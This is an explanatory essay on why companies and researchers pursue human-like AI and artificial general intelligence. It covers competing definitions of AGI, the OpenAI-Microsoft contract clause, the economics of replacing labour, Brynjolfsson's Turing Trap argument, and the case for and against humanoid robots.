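# Why people want to build human-like minds and artificial general intelligence

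## What "human-like" and "general" mean, and how they became goals

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Most AI has a narrow purpose, such as recommending a film or spotting a tumour on a scan. Since the field began, some researchers have wanted to build a machine with a mind like a person's, or a machine that can do whatever a person's mind can do. The second aim is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several of the world's richest companies pursue it openly.

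In late 2026 the strongest AI systems converse fluently, write most of the code at the companies that make them, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and people who agree on the facts about these systems still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

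### Four ways to resemble a person

A machine can most visibly resemble a person in its body, with two legs, two arms and a face. A machine without a body can still have a human manner, with a warm voice, the word "I", jokes and apologies. Human-like behaviour is a more demanding standard. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) count a system's behaviour as human-like when its judgments resemble people's across a range of mental tasks, including their errors, their uncertainty and the way their answers vary from person to person. A chatbot that prints "hmm, let me think" has a human manner. If it also falls for the same trick questions as people, about as often, its behaviour is human-like too.

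That still leaves open how the machine works inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the right one. It would talk like a person without doing any thinking. To keep such questions apart, Ying and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems: the problem the system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A machine can match people at one level and differ at the other two.

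Looking inside a model is of limited help in judging whether it understands the world. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that simple statistical models, called probes, could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of language models (the systems behind chatbots) as they processed the place's name. The result was widely shared online as a sign that language models understand the world instead of parroting text. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, then tried a similar probe on a small untrained network. They fed the network data on places in ten footballing nations, including coordinates blurred by noise and many columns of random numbers. The probe still recovered a rough world map.

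The comparison is not quite fair, because Altmeyer and colleagues put the coordinates into the input themselves, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's models got only names and must have learned the geography in training. It does support the narrower conclusion that finding a meaningful pattern inside a model does not show that the model understands anything as a person would. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human thoughts, feelings or intentions to things that are not human. This tendency makes people more likely to overestimate than underestimate how human-like a model is.

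### Human-like is not human-level

A system is "human-level" at a task if it does the task as well as people do, by whatever method. An ordinary machine can be human-level or human-like without being both.

| Machine | Body | Manner | Behaviour | Inner workings | Level of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | None | None | Often plays moves no person would consider | Unlike a player's: searches vast numbers of positions | Far above any human, at one game |
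| Chatbot | None | Strongly human-like | Human-like in part | Disputed | Above experts at some mental tasks, below ordinary people at others |
| Humanoid robot | Human-like | Depends on whether its makers add a voice and a face | Depends on its software | Usually unlike a person's | Still below people at much manual work |

Researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft built a chess program, Maia, that plays much more like a person than ordinary engines do, but loses to them. They trained it on millions of amateur games to predict the move a person of a given strength would make, including blunders.

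Tests of AI often blur the difference. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine well-known tests of social and common-sense reasoning and put them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one task, judging whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the gap may come from the format, since participants moved sliders instead of choosing from the fixed options in the original tests. Even so, a machine that matched the answer key perfectly on that task would score above human level while answering quite unlike the participants. Ying and colleagues think tests should measure resemblance to people on questions about humour or moral permissibility, where no authority fixes the right answer. In proving theorems, though, copying human errors could do harm.

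Someone who wants a companion or a model of the mind has reason to build a system that resembles a human mind, while someone who wants cures or cheap labour has reason to aim for human-level ability and may not care about the resemblance.

### From the imitation game to the AI companies

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is the usual starting point. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague and replaced it with a party game, the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The messages are typed to hide body and voice, and Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The game tests behaviour, and it rewards resembling a person more than being capable. Turing noted that a machine could give itself away by doing arithmetic too well, and would need to make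 mistakes on purpose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre observes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that language models now routinely pass some forms of the test.

Five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In the proposal, simulating the mind and matching its achievements were one project, but they later became separate goals. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a field that once used computer models to understand human cognition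 and has lately turned towards systems that could surpass or replace it.

Most of the working systems of the following decades were narrow, and people who still wanted to reach the original goal needed a name for it. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. He meant systems that would rival the human brain and could serve in practically any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. Around 2002, the researcher Shane Legg independently suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book on thinking machines. The book came out in 2007, and the name caught on.

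Legg later founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Aguirre quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Google bought the company in 2014. Legg and Hassabis now write "As we near AGI" in the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founding press release, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic in 2021. Aguirre says all three companies were founded specifically to develop AGI, but he quotes only DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic introduced itself as a safety and research company working on reliable, interpretable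 and steerable systems, which is compatible with aiming at AGI but doesn't announce it as the goal.

### Three definitions of AGI

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reported in 2024 that few people agree on what AGI is. This disagreement makes announcements about AGI hard to interpret. Many people would accept a loose definition of AGI as AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Stricter definitions differ in ways that affect why anyone would want AGI.

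OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require a system to think like a person. It measures performance at paid work, which, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing as well as mental work. Someone who sets the goal this way seems to want the output of labour without the labourer, and that output is worth a great deal to whoever sells it. Yet in the same sentence OpenAI commits itself to a charitable purpose, making AGI benefit all of humanity.

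Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI. People's abilities vary so much that there is no single human level, and a machine may be far ahead of people in one ability and far behind in another. He defines AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A chess program is highly competent but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Full AGI, in his definition, combines all three at or above the level of top human experts across essentially every mental task and can learn new skills, a standard no individual person meets. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every mental task and, in his version,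 outperforms even their combined expertise.

Aguirre chose these properties because he wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three and allow the rest, which he calls Tool AI. In his view, someone who wants only better medicines could get them from capable tools under human direction. Wanting autonomy as well requires a further reason, and Aguirre says the companies' reason is to replace workers wholesale.

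One definition of AGI is financial and comes from a contract. From 2019, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to wording about outperforming humans, similar to that in OpenAI's Charter, so the sum may have been one of two conditions. Aguirre gives the figure as revenue, which would be much easier to reach than the same amount of profit.

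The threshold reflects what OpenAI and Microsoft were bargaining over, and it is poor evidence of why anyone at OpenAI wanted to build AGI, including whether the point was to repay investors. The companies needed a date on which Microsoft's rights would end, but OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. A large sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", and it protects the investor.

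The number did not last either. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that they gave the public no clear definition, criteria or names of panellists. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had published new principles (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*) that use the term AGI twice without defining it, compared with about a dozen times in the Charter.

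Some critics think the vagueness helps to raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a promise with no clear content and no deadline can hold investors' attention for years, because nobody can show that it has failed. The argument explains how an undefined goal could attract money, but it does not show that anyone kept the goal undefined for that reason. It also fits the Microsoft contract poorly, because the vagueness became a liability there as soon as large payments depended on the meaning of "AGI".

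### Motive, justification and incentive

A definition of AGI can suggest why someone might want it, but finding out why particular people do want it is harder. It helps to distinguish motives, justifications and incentives. A motive is what moves someone to act. A justification is the reason that person gives others. An incentive is a reward that comes with the act, whether or not the person cares about it. For example, a surgeon may operate out of love of the craft, honestly tell the patient that the operation will help, and collect a fee.

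OpenAI's 2015 press release offers a justification, and Microsoft had a financial incentive, but neither fact establishes a motive. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft's planners were aiming for a $92 billion return on its early investments of about $13 billion.

A stated reason is weak evidence of motive because people with quite different motives would give the same one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 founders who sincerely want to benefit humanity would announce that aim, and so would 90 of every 100 who mainly want to get rich. Hearing the announcement then multiplies the odds that a founder is sincere by 95/90, or about 1.06, so we learn almost nothing from it. Sincere people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy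 Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position.

Private papers are better evidence, though imperfect. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case made thousands of pages public. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had asked how to reach a personal fortune of $1 billion if the company became for-profit, and called this a "secondary consideration", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*. In 2017, while the founders discussed how to present such a change, Musk wrote that they must "not lose moral high ground", as The Decoder also reported. Brockman's note shows that he was thinking about money but ranked it below something else. Musk cared how the founders' reasons would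 sound, but people do that whether or not they believe the reasons they give. The evidence is also selective, because lawyers choose which pages to show a court.

The Information reported that AGI was in the background throughout the trial in 2026, but hardly anyone discussed it directly. The judge told the jury that the case was about broken promises and barred both sides from going into detail on AGI's risks.

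Actions can be better evidence of motive than words, but only when different motives would lead to different actions, and often they wouldn't. OpenAI said it made its 2019 deal with Microsoft because of the cost of computing power. A founder who cared only about safe and beneficial AGI might have signed that deal, and so might one who cared only about wealth. A choice between making money and serving the mission would be better evidence.

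## The economic motive

We can estimate the financial reward for building AGI without settling what any founder privately wants. People who think it would exceed the reward for any other product usually argue along these lines:

1. Wages are the largest cost in the economy.
2. A company can sell a general system into every sector, and a narrow one only into its own.
3. Employers will pay more to replace a worker than to assist one.
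4. So AGI is worth more to its seller than any narrow product.

The first premise is close to plain fact. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson notes in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that labour is the biggest item in almost every company's budget. A supermarket spends more on stock than on staff, but much of what it pays its suppliers goes to the suppliers' own workers. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that a little over half of the world's income goes to people for their work. The second and third premises need more defence.

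### Why replacing workers would pay

Aguirre gives a critic's account of why companies want AGI. He says curiosity drove most AI research until around 2020, when large companies took over and researchers lost control of its direction. He thinks the companies are fairly honest about wanting to raise society's productivity and make a profit. A general system appeals to them because they can try it in every sector at once. He says they avoid publicly discussing a third reason, that AGI could replace workers one for one. Lesser systems can make people more productive and even displace some of them, but he thinks only AGI could fully replace people who think for a living.

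The economic motive explains the investment in artificial general intelligence better than it explains the goal of building it, because Turing and the Dartmouth group wanted thinking machines decades before there was a market for them.

Aguirre says companies talk freely behind closed doors about wanting to replace workers, but outsiders can't check this. He also cites a public appeal for start-up ideas from Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. Y Combinator contrasts older business software, which made workers slightly more efficient, with AI agents that "automate the work entirely", and suggests that the opportunity could produce another hundred companies worth $1 billion or more. But the appeal is for "vertical" agents, which each serve one industry. Y Combinator evidently expects specialised products to replace workers, so its appeal supports Aguirre's claim that companies want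 replacement but counts against his view that replacement requires AGI. The frontier labs may profit either way, since many specialised products run on their general models.

On the third premise, Aguirre says that you won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but a company will pay thousands to replace you. Suppose an analyst costs her employer $100,000 a year and produces about that much. A tool that makes her 20 percent more productive is worth up to $20,000 a year, and a system that does her whole job is worth up to $100,000. The premise holds for tools that help a little, but a tool that tripled her output would be worth up to $200,000, more than replacing her. Companies do pay for powerful assistance. A Bloomberg terminal, the data service on many traders' desks, costs roughly $30,000 a year and doesn't replace the trader.

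The best reason to expect general AI to earn more than narrow AI is that jobs are bundles of tasks. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations in 2018 and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them but all of the tasks in none. The standard American list of occupations, for example, gives 27 tasks for radiologists, and reading mammograms is only one. A hospital that buys a perfect mammogram reader still needs someone to comfort patients and plan their care with other doctors, so it keeps paying a salary. A company selling a system that does all 27 tasks could charge for the whole job instead of a single task.

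AI companies have begun to make a similar argument to investors. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell buyers of its shares that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. The Journal's sources said Anthropic reached this figure by counting all the work its models could do, which covers human labour as well as spending on software (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). By comparison, all the technology companies in a broad index of American shares took in $2.4 trillion in 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has a large AI business, had already claimed a $28.5 trillion market when it prepared to sell shares. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that $26.5 trillion of this was for AI, including $22.7 trillion for business applications.

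A company selling shares has an incentive to give a large figure for its market, meaning what it would earn if it won every possible customer. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called SpaceX's estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). The article notes that Uber once counted nearly every journey in 175 countries as its market. It also gives an example of an estimate that proved too low. In 1997 Amazon described its market as the $90 billion the world spent on books. These claims are poor forecasts, but they show that AI companies now expect investors to find the replacement of labour attractive.

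### The arithmetic of the prize

A more modest estimate needs only four numbers. Take world output as $100 trillion a year, the figure Aguirre uses, and suppose that 55 percent of it pays for labour. Suppose also that AI takes over a tenth of that work and that its sellers charge a fifth of the wages it replaces:

$100 trillion × 0.55 × 0.10 × 0.20 = $1.1 trillion a year

The first two numbers are roughly right. The last two are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

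| Share of paid work automated | Price: 1/50 of the wage | Price: 1/5 of the wage | Price: 1/2 of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $55 billion | $550 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 10 percent | $110 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 30 percent | $330 billion | $3.3 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

The price a seller of AGI can charge matters just as much to it as the share of work machines could do, though arguments about AGI usually concern the share. If several companies offer systems of about the same quality, competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, however much the work used to cost. A company could then automate a great deal of labour and earn little from it. Valuing the work at current wages also assumes that wages stay fixed, but people who compete with cheap machines may accept less, which would lower the price sellers could charge.

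Current sales are far below $1.1 trillion. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Together these are close to the $110 billion in the table, though much of the revenue comes from assisting workers. Anthropic's figure also includes the full value of sales through partners, while OpenAI's does not. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had sales of $115.8 billion in one quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. Those chip sales are largely spending by other companies that hope to earn money from AI.

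Anthropic's revenue was only about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts the company's net loss at $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of this loss was on paper, because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes it owed rose in value as the company did. In the first half of 2026, the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

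Anthropic ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. That value reflects all the profits investors expect in the future, so it isn't directly comparable with a year's sales. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion valuation requires $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031, more than Google makes now. They assumed that investors want a 10 percent annual return, that the shares will cost 21.3 times the company's yearly earnings in 2031, and that it will keep 23.7 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. On those assumptions, five full years of growth from $2 trillion would require nearer $640 billion in revenue, so they may have started from a lower valuation.

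To justify the price its investors paid, one company would need about half of the $1.1 trillion market within five years. Those investors must expect AI to take over more than a tenth of the world's work, to sell for more than a fifth of a human worker's wage, or to earn a lot in other ways, such as assisting workers or creating new products. Bernstein and Cummings think the optimism looks like a bubble, though they say they could be wrong.

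Customers have hardly started to shift their spending from wages to AI. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. This means that the largest companies, which have had access to these models for years, haven't yet found a way to replace much of their payroll with them. Optimists take the low share as a sign of how much room is left for growth.

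The incentive grows once a company has committed to buying computing power. Bernstein and Cummings put Anthropic's commitments at $795 billion over ten years, about $516 billion of which it cannot cancel. The total averages almost $80 billion a year, more than its third-quarter rate of sales. Fried notes that many of its customers pay by usage and have not committed to future purchases. Whatever its founders originally wanted, a company in this position needs enormous sales, and most of the money it could compete for is now spent on wages.

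### What everyone else would gain

Profit for the seller differs from benefit to the public, although builders often present them together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This lets directors forgo some profit, but only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty.

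The public case begins with productivity, the value people produce per hour of work. In the $1.1 trillion example, employers pay that amount and save $5.5 trillion in wages. They may keep the $4.4 trillion difference as profit, but if they compete, much of it reaches customers as lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. Companies might keep a larger share of the value of AI if only a few of them control it.

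If workers replaced by AI find equally productive work, world output rises by 4.4 to 5.5 percent, depending on how much of the AI's price is profit and how much pays for computing and power. Over a decade, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. A trillion-dollar market for machine labour could therefore develop without dramatically changing economic growth.

Economists have made more careful versions of this calculation. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks in the United States and that companies would find it worth using for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI would cut labour costs in such tasks by about 27 percent, and their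 total cost by 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. With some extra investment, he expected output to rise by around 1 percent.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were more hopeful that year. They expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries best placed to use it, which would compound to 4 to 14 percent over ten years.

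In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether economic growth could speed up about tenfold, to around 30 percent a year. A company can use the income from AI workers to build more of them, which then earn more income, while the human population can't grow quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu found such growth plausible if AI could substitute for human labour across the economy, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted because regulation or shortages of physical inputs might hold it back.

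These estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different levels of AI capability. Acemoglu estimated the gain from doing a small share of existing work more cheaply, and left out most of what might come from new products or faster science. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed something close to AGI. Acemoglu's inputs also come from studies of models available around 2023, and are probably out of date now that systems can finish a day's programming on their own. If his method is right, his low estimate should rise as AI takes on more tasks. Still, the prospect of explosive growth does not justify a product that only reduces the cost of customer service.

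Besides raising growth, machines could make up for some of the labour shortage in countries with ageing populations, where fewer workers have to support more retired people. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose populations were ageing faster had adopted more industrial robots, so employers already respond to shortages in this way. People might also choose to work less. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in rich countries have risen roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less, so higher productivity doesn't bring leisure by itself.

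Brynjolfsson accepts that automation raises productivity, but points out that no economic law guarantees everyone a share of the gain. He also doubts that replacing people is the best way to create that gain.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson separates automation, which uses a machine in place of a worker, from augmentation, which uses it to let a worker do more or do new things. He criticizes the pursuit of what he calls human-like AI, meaning machines that replicate human abilities, whether or not they resemble people in other ways. A dishwasher, for example, replaces a person washing dishes without looking or thinking like that person. His argument depends on engineers choosing something people already do and trying to match it.

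A machine designed to do people's work will, if it succeeds, be a substitute for them. Those people lose bargaining power because an employer can manage without them. Brynjolfsson argues that an employer can't own the know-how in an experienced worker's head, so it has to pay her and listen to her. Once a machine contains the same know-how, its owner can copy it, sell it and gather it in one place. Economic power then becomes concentrated, and political power tends to follow. A government could still share out the proceeds, but the people receiving them would have little to bargain with if the owners changed their minds. Brynjolfsson uses the term "Turing Trap" for this state, in which people without power have no way to get out.

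Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating humans wastes the technology. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job the Greeks did, people would have had free pots and tunics, unlimited incense for the sick and a great deal of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Brynjolfsson says that most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that no ancient king could buy, and that about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Likewise, Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

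The Daedalus story is a good argument against building machines that copy a fixed list of jobs, but a weaker one against building AGI, because inventing things is also a job that people do. If Daedalus had automated invention along with pottery, his machines might have developed vaccines quite quickly. Brynjolfsson himself says solving intelligence would help solve many of the world's other problems.

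Brynjolfsson thinks companies have too many incentives to automate work, even if augmenting workers is worth more. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown the task is possible, and because a supervisor can easily hand it to a graduate student. For half a century, philosophers also listed things computers would never do, such as master chess, and researchers took each one as a challenge. Managers find it simpler to put a machine into one step of an existing process than to redesign the process, and they can measure the saving immediately. Investors like businesses that can grow without hiring more people.

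Taxes also favour replacing workers with machines. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe tax on their profits, but the government also collects payroll and income taxes from the first company and its workers. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term investment gains. The tax on equipment affects an employer's choice between a machine and a worker more directly. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. The lower tax alone might lead an employer to choose a machine that does the job no better than a person.

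Brynjolfsson doesn't want to slow the technology down. He would tax labour and capital more evenly, pay for training that companies neglect because trained workers can leave, and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for tasks no human could do alone. The last proposal assumes that engineers can tell in advance whether a machine will replace people or help them.

### When automating one person's task helps another

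Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that a machine that takes over one worker's skill may open opportunities to many others who lacked it. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the streets to pass the licensing test. Now anyone with a phone can use a digital map instead. The maps didn't augment taxi drivers, whose wages fell, but they allowed millions of people who could drive but had never learned the streets to offer rides. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone by 2023. These figures count drivers rather than hours worked, and many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week.

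Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also adapt a small mathematical model from Acemoglu. A job has two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the amounts done: Y = min(y₁, y₂). Only specialists do the first task well, while anyone can do the second. Splitting the job between two people wastes some effort, so employers at first hire specialists for both tasks, and everyone else works elsewhere for lower wages. The authors then suppose that a machine takes over the first task.

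In an invented example that meets the model's conditions, ordinary workers can earn $30 an hour elsewhere, and a specialist who does both tasks produces $50 worth of output an hour. When AI does the specialist's part, an ordinary worker produces $75 worth an hour. If the AI costs $30 an hour, employers can pay the worker up to $45, 50% more than before. Specialists lose their wage premium, but ordinary workers outnumber them, and total pay goes up.

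The worker's gain depends on what the AI's owner charges. At $45 an hour, the worker would keep $30 and be no better off than before, and the owner would take the whole benefit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that this could happen. The high price that would make AI labour so profitable for its builders would also leave less for the workers it is supposed to help.

Some of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's examples come from Brynjolfsson's own research. In a study he wrote with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, an AI system suggested replies to people answering technical support calls. The newest and least productive workers improved substantially, while the best hardly improved. In another study, automatic translation raised exports by sellers on eBay by 17.5 percent. It counts as automation because it did a human translator's job, but it also opened foreign markets to people who spoke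 only one language. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect something similar in medicine. AI that diagnoses illness could reduce the value of what the 760,000 American doctors know and let some of the country's 3 million nurses do work now closed to them. They present this as a possibility and do not yet have results to support it.

They add that augmentation can harm people too. Computers and the internet were augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense because they did things no person could do, yet they mostly helped educated workers who were already well paid and displaced clerks and bookkeepers on middle incomes. They therefore think engineers should look for skills that earn a few people very high incomes and build machines that give those skills to everyone.

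This is a good answer to the claim that automation is inherently bad for workers, but it gives less support to building AGI. Every example leaves a second task for a person to do, such as driving the car, calming the customer or nursing the patient, and AGI by definition could do nearly all the mental tasks. Automation already threatens the second task in the leading example, since Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, both find the route and drive the car.

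## Why machines are given human bodies and human manners

Driverless taxis have their cameras and computers built into the car, and the job did not require a machine shaped like a driver. For other manual work, though, investors are putting billions of dollars into machines with legs, arms and a head, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Turing saw no point in giving artificial flesh to a machine that only had to think. The companies that make humanoid robots want them to lift, carry, wipe and fasten things, which requires some kind of body, but it is less obvious why that body should be human-shaped.

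### The case for humanoid robots

People who build human-shaped robots argue that because people made stairs, door handles and screwdrivers to suit human bodies, a machine with a human body could use them without anyone redesigning the workplace. The same machine could then do many jobs, and since it would move as people do, it could learn those jobs by watching people do them.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks sets out these arguments in order to attack them. He quotes the chief executive of the humanoid company Figure, who sees a choice between millions of specialised robots and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". He also reports Elon Musk's estimate that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks does not object to the human shape itself. He started building humanoids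 at MIT in 1992, and a company he founded later sold thousands of them. But he now sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he competes with the humanoid companies for investors' money.

The claim that buildings require human-shaped robots holds for ladders but much less for warehouses. Factories, warehouses and hospitals have flat floors because people push carts and beds around them, and many countries require new public buildings to admit wheelchairs. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a July 2026 announcement of robot software, Google wrote that no single robot fits every task, and that a wheeled rover "excels indoors" while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. The case for legs is stronger in homes with stairs. To use screwdrivers and door handles, a robot needs something like a hand at about the height of a person's hand, but it can move around on wheels just as well.

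The claim about many jobs is stronger. Suppose a small hotel has twenty chores that each take twenty minutes a day. It can't afford twenty machines that sit idle the rest of the day, but it might afford one that does everything, even slowly. A company could also make millions of copies of a single design, which usually lowers the price. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks guessed that prices might drop fourfold at most. He reasons that chips became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking them, whereas a machine that lifts real loads has to stay large and strong. His estimate is based on size and leaves out the savings from mass production, which helped Ford cut the price of the Model T by about two thirds without making it smaller.

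A more serious difficulty is that a robot's generality could come from its software rather than its body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises a layer of intelligence for "any kind of robot". *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, it painted the bridge remarkably well. If one program can control many kinds of robot, buyers don't have to choose between a humanoid and millions of unrelated machines.

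The remaining argument for a human shape is training data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text that people had already written, and nobody has a comparable record of robots moving. Figure says humanoids can fill the gap with ordinary video of people, because a humanoid sees from the same height and bends at the same joints. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. This advantage comes mostly from copying the arms, the hands and the position of the eyes, so a robot with all of those on a wheeled base could learn from most of the same videos. Brooks predicts that within fifteen years most of the robots people call humanoids will have wheels, and some will have three arms.

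### Touch and falls

Brooks's main objection is that a robot that steps into any manual job has to handle objects as well as a person does, and he thinks no amount of video can teach that, because video leaves out touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with numbed fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, which is far more than any robot hand has.

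The builders can answer that machines learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write prose once researchers stopped spelling out how to do the task and supplied enough data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers had first worked out which parts of the signal to keep. Telephone companies, for example, spent decades finding out how much of a voice signal they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it, and speech recognition builds on what they learned. Nobody has yet found a good way to record touch, store it and play it back.

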